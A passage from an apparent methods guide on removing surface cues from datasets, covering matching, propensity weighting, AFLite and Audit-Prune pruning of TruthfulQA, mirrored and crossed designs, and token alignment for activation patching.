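In matching, the researcher pairs each text with a similar one from the other class and discards texts without a partner. Exact matching requires partners to have identical values on the chosen features. Binned matching requires only that their values fall in the same range, as when Devbunova matched evaluation prompts within 30 length bins. Nearest-neighbor matching takes the most similar text available, usually within a maximum distance.

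Exact matching on one yes/no cue gives the same result as down-sampling within rows. For a feature with many values, such as length, exact matching also keeps a share of 1 − D of the data, where D is calculated across all the values as described earlier. This share can be small even when the average lengths are similar.

White and Arase (2026) measured this drawback in *FreqBLiMP*, a study of rare words. They gave language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Some pairs used common words and others used very rare ones. The grammatical sentences averaged 7.8 words with common vocabulary and 7.9 with the rarest, but tokenizers split rare words, so the average number of tokens rose from 9.7 to 14.0. The lower accuracy on rare words could therefore have been due to length in tokens.

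To test this, they matched common-word pairs with rare-word pairs that had the same grammatical construction, using the average token count of each pair's two sentences. They did the matching separately for each of seven models.

| Comparison | Sentence pairs kept | Change in accuracy from common to rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | −1.5 points |
| Matched to within one token | 33.6% | −2.4 points |
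| Matched exactly | 20.7% | −2.7 points |

The decline was larger after matching, so length in tokens doesn't explain it. Length may have been hiding part of the effect, or the matched pairs may differ from the rest in other ways. Matching tends to keep unusually long common-word pairs and unusually short rare-word pairs, and it produces different subsets for models with different tokenizers. White and Arase therefore use the matched results to check their conclusion, not to estimate the size of the effect.

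The confound was severe. The 20.7% figure implies an average D of about 0.79, so token count alone could distinguish common-word from rare-word pairs within a given construction about 90% of the time.

Exact matching becomes impractical when there are several features. Five features with four values each have 1,024 combinations, so with 500 texts per class, the average combination contains less than one text from each class. Nearest-neighbor matching avoids this by combining the features into one distance, such as the sum of squared differences between standardized features. Another option is to match on the propensity score, a surface-only classifier's estimate of the probability that a text belongs to the first class. Two texts with the same propensity score can look quite different. For example, one may be short and contain a digit while the other is long and has none. These differences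 should cancel out across many pairs if the classifier estimates the probabilities well.

Lowering the maximum distance makes the matched items more similar but leaves fewer of them. In one analysis, *Learning to Read Out* measures a model's preference for a correct answer token over an incorrect one, which could depend on the lengths of the vectors the model stores for the two tokens. It keeps a pair of answers only if the longer vector is at most 1.65 times as long as the shorter one, which limits the difference in length but doesn't eliminate it.

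The same paper also uses bins without discarding any data. To test whether a probe for word categories relies on token frequency, length and similar properties, it groups tokens into bins by these properties and shuffles the category labels within each bin. The shuffled labels are still related to the binned properties but no longer to meaning. Training a probe on them shows how much accuracy those properties alone could produce.

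### Weighting by inverse propensity

Weighting keeps every text but changes how much each one counts. The weight is

w = P(class) / P(class | cue)

where P(class) is the class's share of the whole dataset and P(class | cue) is its share among texts with the same value of the cue. A text that is unusual for its class therefore gets a high weight. For the original collection, P(class) is 0.5 and the weights are:

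| Prompts | Count | P(class \| cue) | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with the cue | 900 | 0.861 | 0.58 | 522.5 |
| Other, with the cue | 145 | 0.139 | 3.60 | 522.5 |
| Reasoning, without the cue | 100 | 0.105 | 4.78 | 477.5 |
| Other, without the cue | 855 | 0.895 | 0.56 | 477.5 |

The cue now accounts for 52% of the total weight in each class, so it no longer predicts the class. But 100 reasoning prompts now count as 477.5, so any peculiarity they share has almost five times as much weight as before.

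The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted texts that would give roughly the same precision. The usual formula is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 845 here, compared with the 490 prompts that down-sampling keeps. In the trimmed collection, the weights for digits range only from 0.83 to 1.25, and the effective sample size is 993 out of 1,000.

When there are many features, researchers estimate P(class | features) with a classifier trained only on surface features, then weight each text by the inverse of its estimated probability. The main weakness of this method, called inverse propensity weighting, is that a small error in a low probability changes the weight greatly. A text with an estimated probability of 0.001 gets ten times the weight of one with 0.01.

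*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization Ability* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) reweights the examples in SNLI and MultiNLI. It trains BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using ten-fold cross-validation. It then weights each example by 1/((1 − ε)P + ε), where P is the estimated probability of the example's true label and ε is a smoothing constant. With P = 0.001, the weight is 1,000 without smoothing and about 91 with ε = 0.01. The weights are then rescaled so that the three labels have equal total weight.

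The table shows results for models trained on the weighted SNLI data and tested on unweighted data. The hard items are again those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. SICK is a separate dataset that pairs its sentences automatically.

| Smoothing (ε) | Hypothesis-only AUC | Full model, SNLI | Full model, hard items | Full model, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no weights | 0.850 | 87.0% | 73.8% | 52.1% |
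| 0.1 | 0.775 | 83.6% | 76.0% | 53.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.532 | 78.9% | 75.4% | 52.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.478 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| 0 | 0.478 | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.6% |

With the smoothing term ε set to 0.01, the hypothesis-only model learned almost nothing useful for SNLI. The full model lost eight points on the ordinary test set, where the cues still predict the label, and gained less than two on the hard items. With less smoothing, the hypothesis-only AUC fell below 0.5, which means the weights overcorrected and introduced a slightly reversed cue. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated probabilities.

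The benefits were less consistent on MultiNLI. A smoothing constant of 0.02 reduced the hypothesis-only AUC from 0.725 to 0.485. It raised the full model's accuracy on the separate dataset JOCI from 41.2% to 48.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the hard items from 66.2% to 62.2%.

BERT reads the hypothesis for meaning as well as form, so these weights also penalize examples whose hypothesis is informative for a legitimate reason.

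In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), Gong and Wen use the same kind of weights to compare revisions instead of texts. They studied programs that repeatedly revise a prompt to improve a language model's accuracy. For each revision, they recorded whether it increased a feature, such as the number of words or worked examples, and how accuracy changed. But the programs don't choose revisions at random. For instance, they might add instructions mainly to prompts that already have low accuracy.

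Gong and Wen therefore fitted a logistic regression that used the state of the earlier prompt to predict whether a revision would increase the feature. The predictors included the prompt's length, its number of examples, the model and dataset used, and how much room there was for improvement. They weighted each revision by the overall frequency of its observed outcome (an increase or no increase) divided by the estimated probability of that outcome, and capped the weights at 10. The text features determine which revisions are compared, and the weights balance the earlier prompts.

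In the main analysis of 2,095 revisions, which used features rated by GPT-4o, the weights changed the estimates by an average of 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. That isn't negligible, since the two effects that remained significant after correction for multiple testing were about 6 points each. With features computed from the text, longer prompts were associated with a 9.7-point gain on sequential tasks and a 6.0-point loss on questions that require several facts.

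Gong and Wen consider these results observational associations. They didn't measure everything that influences a program's choice of revision, such as its record of earlier failures, and one revision often changes several features at once. The two kinds of feature also sometimes give conflicting results. Gong and Wen treat word count as the counterpart of GPT-4o's rating of irrelevant content, but on sequential tasks that rating was associated with a loss of 6.0 points, while word count was associated with a gain.

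### AFLite and pruning by predictability

The methods so far require a list of cues. Classifier-guided pruning instead removes the texts whose labels a classifier finds easiest to predict. As Namjoo and colleagues recount, this approach goes back to AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced with the dataset WinoGrande and Le Bras and colleagues generalized in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding of every text with a fixed language model.
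2. Split the texts at random, train a linear classifier on the embeddings in one part, and predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Calculate each text's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable texts and return to step 2 with the rest.
5. Stop at a chosen size, or when too few texts are still highly predictable.

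Suppose a text is in the held-out part of 32 splits and the classifiers label it correctly in 30 of them. Its predictability is 0.94, so AFLite will probably remove it early.

AFLite reduces any information in the embeddings that a linear classifier can use to predict the label, including cues that nobody listed in advance. But embeddings also represent meaning, so AFLite may remove a text because its content makes the label obvious. The researcher also can't easily tell which cues the deleted texts contained.

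### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues designed Audit-Prune for datasets that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. It uses the six-feature classifier from their audit of TruthfulQA, so it is clear which features guide the pruning. It removes whole pairs, which keeps the labels balanced.

Each pair gets a score for how strongly it reinforces the cues in the dataset:

b = Σ |β| · |Δz|, summed over the features on which the pair follows the overall trend

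Here Δz is the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer on one feature, measured in standard deviations, and β is the classifier's weight for that feature. A pair follows the trend on a feature if its difference has the same sign as the average difference in the dataset. A feature adds nothing if the pair goes against the trend on it.

For a simplified example, suppose correct answers tend to contain more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for length. In one pair, the correct answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations but shorter than the incorrect one, so the score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. In another, the correct answer has fewer negations but is 2 standard deviations longer, so the score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Audit-Prune would remove the first pair before the second.

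After each removal, the procedure recalculates the standard deviations, the average differences and the classifier's weights, and repeats the audit with five-fold cross-validation. It stops removing pairs once the AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold, which was 0.53 for the released dataset. It then goes through the removed pairs and restores each one that doesn't push the AUC above the threshold, repeating this until a complete pass restores none.

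Both the refitting and the restoring made a large difference on TruthfulQA. When Namjoo and colleagues scored all pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, probably because the trend changes after enough negation-heavy pairs are gone and the old scores no longer identify the pairs that matter. With refitting, Audit-Prune reached an AUC below 0.51 and still kept 401 pairs. At the threshold of 0.53, it removed 403 of the 790 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476.

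The method makes one choice at a time, so it may not find the largest possible subset. Audit-Prune kept 536 pairs at a threshold of 0.56 but only 497 at 0.57, even though a looser threshold should allow more pairs to stay.

### How well TruthfulQA-476 is balanced

The released subset, TruthfulQA-476, contains 60% of the original pairs. The table compares it with subsets of the same size chosen by AFLite or at random. Namjoo and colleagues adapted AFLite to pairs, using 64 classifiers per round. The last column gives the correlation between the rankings of 14 language models on the subset and on the full benchmark.

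| Subset | Six-feature accuracy | Six-feature AUC | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 0.689 | 0.715 | 1 |
| 476 pairs, random | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| 476 pairs, AFLite | 0.581 | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| 476 pairs, Audit-Prune | 0.522 | 0.528 | 0.915 |

The AUC comparison favors Audit-Prune because it uses the same six features that Audit-Prune balances by removing pairs. AFLite reduces what embeddings can predict, so it would be surprising if it did as well on this measure. The table shows that Audit-Prune does what it was designed to do, but not that its subset contains fewer cues overall than AFLite's. To test that, researchers would have to score both subsets with features that neither method used.

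The ranking correlation of 0.915 is somewhat low for a subset of this size. Across 50 random subsets, the average was 0.961, and 8% scored below 0.915. The low correlation isn't necessarily a defect, since some models may have done well on the full benchmark partly by using the cues, in which case removing the cues should change the ranking.

Pruning also changed the mix of topics. Only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition survived, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category "Misconceptions" and all 11 about mistakes of location. Both answers in a pair are about the same topic, so the new mix doesn't help a classifier separate correct from incorrect answers. But a score on the subset is weak evidence of how well a model answers questions about politics or nutrition.

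Shrinking a dataset without selecting for balance does not remove its surface cues. Namjoo and colleagues audited 95 pairs from a short version of TruthfulQA, whose items other researchers had chosen to predict a model's performance on the full benchmark. The AUC was 0.702, about the same as for 100 random pairs.

To test whether pruning changes what classifiers learn, they trained classifiers on the embeddings of nine language models. They then tested the classifiers on the two sets of 131 answer pairs described earlier, one with inverted cues and one written naturally. The table shows the share of pairs in which the classifiers chose the true answer, averaged across all nine classifiers from the published results.

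| Training data | Inverted cues | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| 476 pairs, random | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| TruthfulQA-476 | 58.5% | 60.6% |

Training on the pruned pairs instead of all 790 improved accuracy on the inverted answers for eight of the nine classifiers, and the gain was statistically significant for five. Accuracy on the natural answers did not change significantly for any classifier. Pruning therefore seems to reduce reliance on the cues without much loss of accuracy on natural answers. But the classifiers for Llama-3.2-3B and BGE-large stayed below 50% on the inverted answers, so they probably still used some of the cues.

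The inverted answers are an extreme test. The language model that wrote them often produced strange sentences when fitting a negation and a hedge into a false answer. One begins "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards". An automatic check found that the restyling had changed the claim in 40 of 111 pairs, although Namjoo and colleagues confirmed every pair's labels against written sources.

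Even a small remaining difference can matter. The six features barely separate the answers in TruthfulQA-476 (AUC 0.528), but the six-feature classifier still learned a rule from that difference. After training, its accuracy on the natural answers rose from 59.5% to 67.9%, but it still chose the false answer in every inverted pair, where the cues were strong and reversed.

### Why the audit has to be repeated

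Namjoo and colleagues describe the AUC of 0.528 as a post-selection estimate because Audit-Prune used the AUC on these same pairs to decide when to stop and which pairs to restore. Cross-validation can't correct for this selection, so some of the improvement may come from removing pairs that happened to raise the AUC in this sample.

Balancing a sample also does not change its sources. If a researcher deletes 30 reasoning prompts with digits and 30 other prompts without them from the trimmed collection, digits will appear in 60 of the 470 prompts left in each class. But the next batch from the same sources will probably again contain digits in about 18% of reasoning prompts and 12% of the others.

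Researchers can use held-out data to test both the pruning rule and the pruned data. To check whether the rule generalizes, they can first set aside part of the data. They use the rest to set the feature weights and the score above which a pair is removed, then apply this rule to the reserved pairs and audit what remains. To check whether a model can still learn a cue from the pruned data, they can train a surface-only classifier on those data and test it on untouched texts. Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis-only AUCs come from a test of this second kind.

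The audit must also include features that were not used for pruning. AFLite made its subset less predictable from embeddings, but the six surface features still separated the subset's answers with an AUC of 0.603. TruthfulQA-476 could, conversely, contain cues that the six features miss but embeddings or individual word counts would reveal.

The new features should differ in kind from the old ones. When Namjoo and colleagues added 13 words such as "without" and "hardly" to their list of negations, the AUC on the full TruthfulQA changed by less than 0.0002. Counts of all words or of short character sequences would be a more demanding test. Pruning with every available feature would leave none for this check, and Namjoo and colleagues warn that a large set of features could make Audit-Prune overfit.

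Both checks need enough data. With 476 pairs and randomly swapped labels, the AUC averages 0.496 with a standard deviation of 0.020, so an audit can detect leakage only if the AUC is above about 0.53. With a third as many pairs, that threshold rises to about 0.55. A researcher who has pruned a small dataset heavily may therefore have too few texts left to show that the pruning worked.

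## How can a new dataset be built with balanced classes?

Researchers who write new texts can balance the classes from the start instead of discarding texts later. They can give every text a counterpart with the same cue words and the opposite label, edit existing texts until the label changes, or combine every value of a cue with every value of the concept. They still have to audit the result, because writers' habits and later filtering can upset the balance.

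### Mirrored sets

In a mirrored set, each cue appears equally often under both labels. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, built one from a test of argument comprehension. In each item, the model has to choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects a reason to a claim.

BERT scored 77% in its best run, close to the 79.8% average of untrained people. But it reached 71% when given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of all items, "not" appears in only one of the warrants, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. A rule that chooses the warrant with "not" in those items and guesses on the rest would be right 57% of the time. On the test items alone, it would be right only 51.5% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

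The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore mirror an item by negating its claim, which makes the other warrant correct:

| Claim | Correct warrant |
|---|---|
| Google is not a harmful monopoly | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
| Google is a harmful monopoly | All other search engines redirect to Google |

A model that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant for an item and its mirrored copy, so it gets exactly one of the two right. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored set, its median accuracy fell from 71.2% to 50.5%, and its best run reached 53%. They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The scores fit that conclusion, but it applies only to what BERT learned from about 1,200 training items, which it could often answer without the claim.

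Mirroring balances the warrants but not the combinations of claim and warrant. If every original claim were affirmative, the rule "choose the warrant with 'not', unless the claim is negated" would still be right in 61% of the items it applies to. Niven and Kao report that models trained on mirrored data beat chance, and they attribute this to cues in the combination of claim and warrant. The simpler networks in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, did no better than guessing after similar training.

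Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, mirrored both the claim and the evidence. They started from FEVER, in which the task is to classify whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Annotators had often made false claims by adding a negation, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in claims labelled "refutes". *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a classifier given only the claim was right 79% of the time on these two labels, compared with 92% for one also given the evidence.

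For each original pair, Schuster and colleagues wrote a new claim and new evidence that state a contrary fact. Combining old and new sentences gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | supports | refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | refutes | supports |

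Every sentence appears once with each label, so every word in the claims and in the evidence is split evenly between the labels, including words that nobody suspected of being cues. The test set, FeverSymmetric, has 956 pairs made from 239 originals. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.3% on the symmetric ones, where two other models also scored below 60%.

The labels seem reliable, since two annotators agreed with them in 94% of a sample of 285 pairs. But writing the sentences by hand was too expensive for a training set. A later version in *ProoFVer* (2021) has 1,420 pairs, compared with 145,449 training claims in FEVER. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce models' reliance on cues during training. The best method in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a claim-only model to identify the cues, and it raised BERT's score on the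 symmetric pairs by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the result as 66.25%, far below the same model's 84.46% on ordinary FEVER pairs.

FeverSymmetric also leaves a joint cue. In the Tim Roth example, a model could answer all four pairs correctly by checking whether "English" or "American" appears in both sentences.

For probes that see only one sentence, researchers can balance the classes by using each word equally often in true and false sentences. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Warsaw is in Poland" are true, while "Paris is in Poland" and "Warsaw is in France" are false. Each word occurs equally often in both classes, so word counts can't be used to distinguish them. A probe could still rely on how often "Paris" and "France" occur together in ordinary text instead of detecting truth.

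### Counterfactual revision and contrast sets

Researchers can also start from real texts. In counterfactual revision (Kaushik et al., 2020), people change a text just enough to change its label. For example, "The plot is amazing" might become "The plot is anything but amazing". The edited text keeps the original's subject, style and most of its words, so these shared features cannot explain a difference between the two. Contrast sets, introduced the same year by Matt Gardner and colleagues, apply the idea to test data.

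In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues worked out when such edits reduce a word's correlation with the label. They use two quantities for each word. The edit sensitivity s is the probability that the edit changed the label, given that the word is in the edited text. The other quantity, e, is the probability that the edit adds the word where it was missing or removes it where it was present. If these quantities are independent of each other and across words, the edited texts are balanced for a word in only three cases:

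- The original texts were already balanced for that word.
- s = ½, so half of the edited texts with the word have a new label.
- e = 1, so every edit adds or removes the word.

The last case isn't practical, because editors would have to add every missing word to every text. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend changing the label about half the time.

This advice applies to the edited texts on their own. Researchers who publish the originals and edits together may need a different rule. Suppose 100 reviews contain "amazing", 80 of them positive and 20 negative, and every edit leaves the word in place:

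| Share of edits that change the label | Edited reviews (positive / negative) | Originals and edits together (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 / 20 | 160 / 40 |
| 50% | 50 / 50 | 130 / 70 |
| 100% | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |

Editing every review to reverse its label creates another mirrored set. If editors keep a word, its correlation with the label in the edited reviews is the reverse of its correlation in the originals, so the two cancel. This doesn't work for words they replace. If they change "amazing" to "awful" in positive reviews and do the reverse in negative ones, both words remain as informative about the label as before.

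Gardner and colleagues examined two existing contrast sets. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median edit sensitivity was 0.429. Many words in the original questions correlated significantly with one answer, but almost none in the edited questions did. Some of that improvement could reflect the test's dependence on sample size. For the movie reviews in IMDb, the median sensitivity was 1, and words in the edited reviews correlated with the labels about as much overall as words in the originals. Each word's correlation could have stayed the same or reversed, and comparing the overall distributions can't show which.

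Edits can also create a new cue. Suppose "not" appears in 10 of 100 positive reviews and 10 of 100 negative ones. Editors make all the positive reviews negative, adding "not" to 60 that lacked it. They make the negative reviews positive by changing adjectives and leave any "not" in place. In the combined set of original and edited reviews, "not" appears in 80 of 200 negative reviews and 20 of 200 positive ones.

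Gardner and colleagues warn that their independence assumptions are unrealistic for human editors, so researchers should monitor word statistics during editing. They cite a 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman that found counterfactually augmented SNLI training data did not generalize better than ordinary data. For newly written texts, Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include. Using more writers averages out personal habits, but not habits that the writers share or pick up from the instructions.

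### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, researchers decide which cues to control and write texts for every combination of cue and concept. For digits and reasoning, the simplest version is:

| | Contains a digit | No digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 250 | 250 |
| Other prompts | 250 | 250 |

Half of the prompts call for reasoning, whether or not they contain a digit. The covariance between cue and concept is

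P(reasoning and digit) − P(reasoning) × P(digit) = 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

If the share of prompts with a digit is the same in both classes, D in the earlier algebra is zero, and the difference between the class means contains only the reasoning direction u. The cells don't have to be the same size. For example, the dataset could have 300 reasoning prompts with a digit and 100 without, and 150 other prompts with a digit and 50 without.

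Researchers can also use the four cells to measure the cue's effect by comparing prompts with and without a digit within each class. But crossing balances only the chosen cues. Devbunova's evaluation-awareness data cross format with context, yet a probe could still have detected the source of each text.

Each additional yes/no cue doubles the number of cells, so five cues and one concept need 64 cells. Crossing each cue with the concept separately would take fewer cells, but a combination of cues could still predict the class, as with the digits and question marks in the earlier example.

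### Aligning tokens for activation patching

Activation patching usually copies activity from one prompt to the same token position in another, so the tokens at each position have to play the same role. Suppose two prompts have the same number of tokens, but one has a two-token subject and a one-token object, while the other has the reverse. Patching the subject's second token would then copy its activity into the wrong word.

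Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a crossed design with strict rules for alignment in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. Each prompt is the start of a sentence, such as "The key near the cabinets", which the model has to continue with "is" or "are". The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The second noun is a distractor, since a model might wrongly match the verb to it.

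One dataset has 280 nouns, divided into 70 blocks of two subjects and two distractors. Each block combines the two subjects, the two distractors, four prepositions, and the singular and plural forms of the distractors, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 pairs. Each distractor form therefore occurs equally often with singular and plural subjects, so it can't be used to predict the verb. No noun appears in more than one block, so researchers can keep whole blocks together when they estimate uncertainty. Treating prompts with the same nouns as independent would make the estimates look too precise.

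Zhang and colleagues accepted a pair only if it met these token rules:

- All five words start and end at the same token positions in both prompts.
- All tokens after the subject are identical.
- "Is" and "are" each add exactly one token, and adding them doesn't change how the tokenizer splits the prompt.

The model also had to choose the correct verb for both prompts, and the SAE had to reconstruct the activations well enough to preserve the model's output. For the main test on Gemma 2 9B, only 337 of 1,984 pairs passed these checks. Further requirements for comparing interventions reduced the number to 252, or 13% of the original pairs.

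Zhang and colleagues kept or removed both prompts in a pair and patched in both directions, so each remaining distractor still occurs equally often with singular and plural subjects despite the heavy filtering. The mix of distractors changed slightly, to 130 plural and 122 singular. The filtering also eliminated 12 of the 62 test blocks, so the results apply to a narrower set of nouns than the original design covered.

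### Text written by language models

Language models can write thousands of matched texts cheaply, but they can also repeat the same cue in all of them. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, using either word occurrences or BERT.

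| Author of the hypotheses | Word-based classifier | BERT | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels in the sample of 300 pairs per source, but its hypotheses also revealed their labels most clearly, so checking the labels wouldn't have exposed the problem. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. Other giveaway words, such as "There" and "sitting", came from the instructions. The classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on human ones, so GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated habits that people also have.

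These models date from 2023, and their instructions did not ask them to avoid cues. The warmth dataset in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* tests a more careful procedure with models from 2026. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,000 families of five responses, ranging from very cold to very warm. Within a family, the facts, the advice and the degree of agreement with the user had to stay the same. Each family contributes one response to every level of warmth, so the topic and the choice of model are balanced across levels. The researchers requested most families in batches of 20 because larger batches had been more repetitive.

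The controls had mixed success. In 503 families the user held a mistaken belief, and an automated review found no response at any level that endorsed it, so warmth did not come with false agreement. The review also found that 94.7% of responses preserved all the required facts. The researchers tried to control length as well, because cold replies tend to be short, but their own audit shows that this only partly worked. The classifiers in the audit had to label responses cold, neutral or warm:

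| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common label | 40.0% |
| Word count | 48.3% |
| Seven surface features | 65.6% |
| TF-IDF word counts | 74.3% |

The seven features measure length, sentences, punctuation and pronouns such as "we" and "you". Some of these may be part of how people express warmth, but length is the clearer problem. Word count looks like a weak cue in this table because the classifier scores one response at a time, and some topics need longer answers than others. The steering experiments instead present the very warm and very cold responses to the same question as two options. The very warm response is longer in 79.5% of families, so choosing the longer option would usually select it.

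A crossed design could address this by requesting a short and a long response at every level of warmth. Researchers could also request several drafts and keep the combination with the most similar lengths. Either way, they would have to count the tokens themselves, because the instructions given to the models weren't enough here.

### A worked checklist

Suppose a researcher wants to compare prompts that require combining two facts with prompts that require looking up only one. The dataset in this example and its figures are invented.

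1. **List the candidate features.** The researcher lists length in tokens, years, adjectives, the correct answer (yes or no), and which people the question names.

2. **Write a template and cross the features.** A reasoning prompt reads: "Ann is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Carl is taller than Dan. They met in 2019. Is Ann taller than Carl?" Its lookup partner ends with "Is Ann taller than Ben?" The researcher crosses both classes with two endings for "They met in" ("2019" and "spring"), four adjectives and two answers, reversing the names in the question to make the answer "no". Lookup questions ask about Ann and Ben or Carl and Dan, and reasoning questions ask about Ann and Carl or Ben and Dan, so each person appears equally often in both classes. This gives 32 prompts per class for each set of four names. Twenty sets give 640 per class.

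3. **Check the tokens.** The researcher chooses names that are single tokens in the model's tokenizer. Each reasoning prompt then has the same length as its lookup partner and differs from it in only one token. "2019" may take more tokens than "spring", but each appears in half of the prompts in both classes.

4. **Try to predict the class without the concept.** The researcher trains surface-only classifiers and keeps all prompts with the same names on one side of the split. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* suggests several related tests, including removing part of the input, shuffling it and replacing content words. Here, a classifier that sees only the question, or the whole prompt with its words shuffled, should score near 50%.

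5. **Remove failures in pairs.** The researcher keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. If it fails on one prompt, both that prompt and its partner go. Suppose 500 pairs remain, of which 270 ask about Ann and 230 ask about Dan.

6. **Repeat the audit.** Partners share the ending, adjective and answer, so those features are still balanced. But in the 270 pairs about Ann, the lookup question names Ben and the reasoning question names Carl, while the pairs about Dan do the reverse. The second person in the chain now appears in 54% of lookup questions and 46% of reasoning questions, an SMD of −0.16. Randomly removing 40 of the pairs about Ann restores the balance and leaves 460 pairs.

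7. **Publish the balance table.** It includes the discarded data, the tokenizer and any feature that the design couldn't balance. In this table, the SMD is reasoning minus lookup.

| Feature | Reasoning (460) | Lookup (460) | SMD with 500 pairs | SMD with 460 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens, mean (SD) | 30.0 (1.0) | 30.0 (1.0) | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a year | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
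| Question names the second person | 50% | 50% | −0.16 | 0 |
| Question names the third person | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Both people appear together in an earlier sentence | 0% | 100% | undefined | undefined |

The last row is a serious problem because a probe could separate the classes perfectly by detecting whether the two names appeared together earlier. Removing more prompts from this template wouldn't help. The researcher could add reasoning prompts that begin "Ann is taller than Ben, who is taller than Carl", which put both names in one sentence but still require combining two facts. If the probe labels these prompts "lookup", it probably relies on the names appearing together.

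## Can a dataset ever be fully balanced, and should it be?

Researchers can't balance a dataset on every feature of its texts, because the property they want to study is also a feature. They have to decide which differences to remove and which to keep. Much of the debate about that choice concerns data for training language models, and only some of the arguments apply to interpretability.

### The case against every single-word correlation

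Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than negative ones, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences.

They accept that the correlation is real and helps anyone who only wants to sort reviews. They object when the goal is to test whether a model understands how language expresses sentiment. Interpretability researchers have a similar goal. If a "positive sentiment" direction responds just as strongly to "hardly amazing" as to "amazing", it is mislabeled, even if the correlation was natural.

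### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that the same argument applies to combinations of words. Their example is a sentiment dataset with only four texts:

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| very | positive | negative |
| not | negative | positive |

Suppose a sentiment dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "not good" and "very bad" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but each pair of words does. A model could fit these texts by learning what "not" means or by memorizing the four pairs. If it memorizes them, it will probably label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess the label of "good" on its own.

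Researchers could balance word pairs too, by adding longer texts that contain "very good" but have a negative label, but combinations of three words would then predict the label. This process ends only when they have balanced combinations as long as the longest text. Every complete text is then equally common with each label, so the dataset contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn.

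Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested how well balancing single words works. They weighted training examples so that the labels were as evenly distributed as possible among the texts containing each word, for every word that appeared at least 100 times. This improved the balance of three datasets, including SNLI. But models trained on the weighted data still showed strong, though somewhat reduced, evidence of the original word biases. The weights also strengthened the association between word pairs and labels.

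Balancing a dataset by reweighting can require giving a few examples very large weights. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 examples containing the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. For contradictions to make up a third of the total weight among these examples, the 13 exceptions would have to count, on average, about 364 times as much as each contradiction. Any word pairs in those 13 examples would gain weight too. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the lack of variety among such exceptions may also keep models from generalizing.

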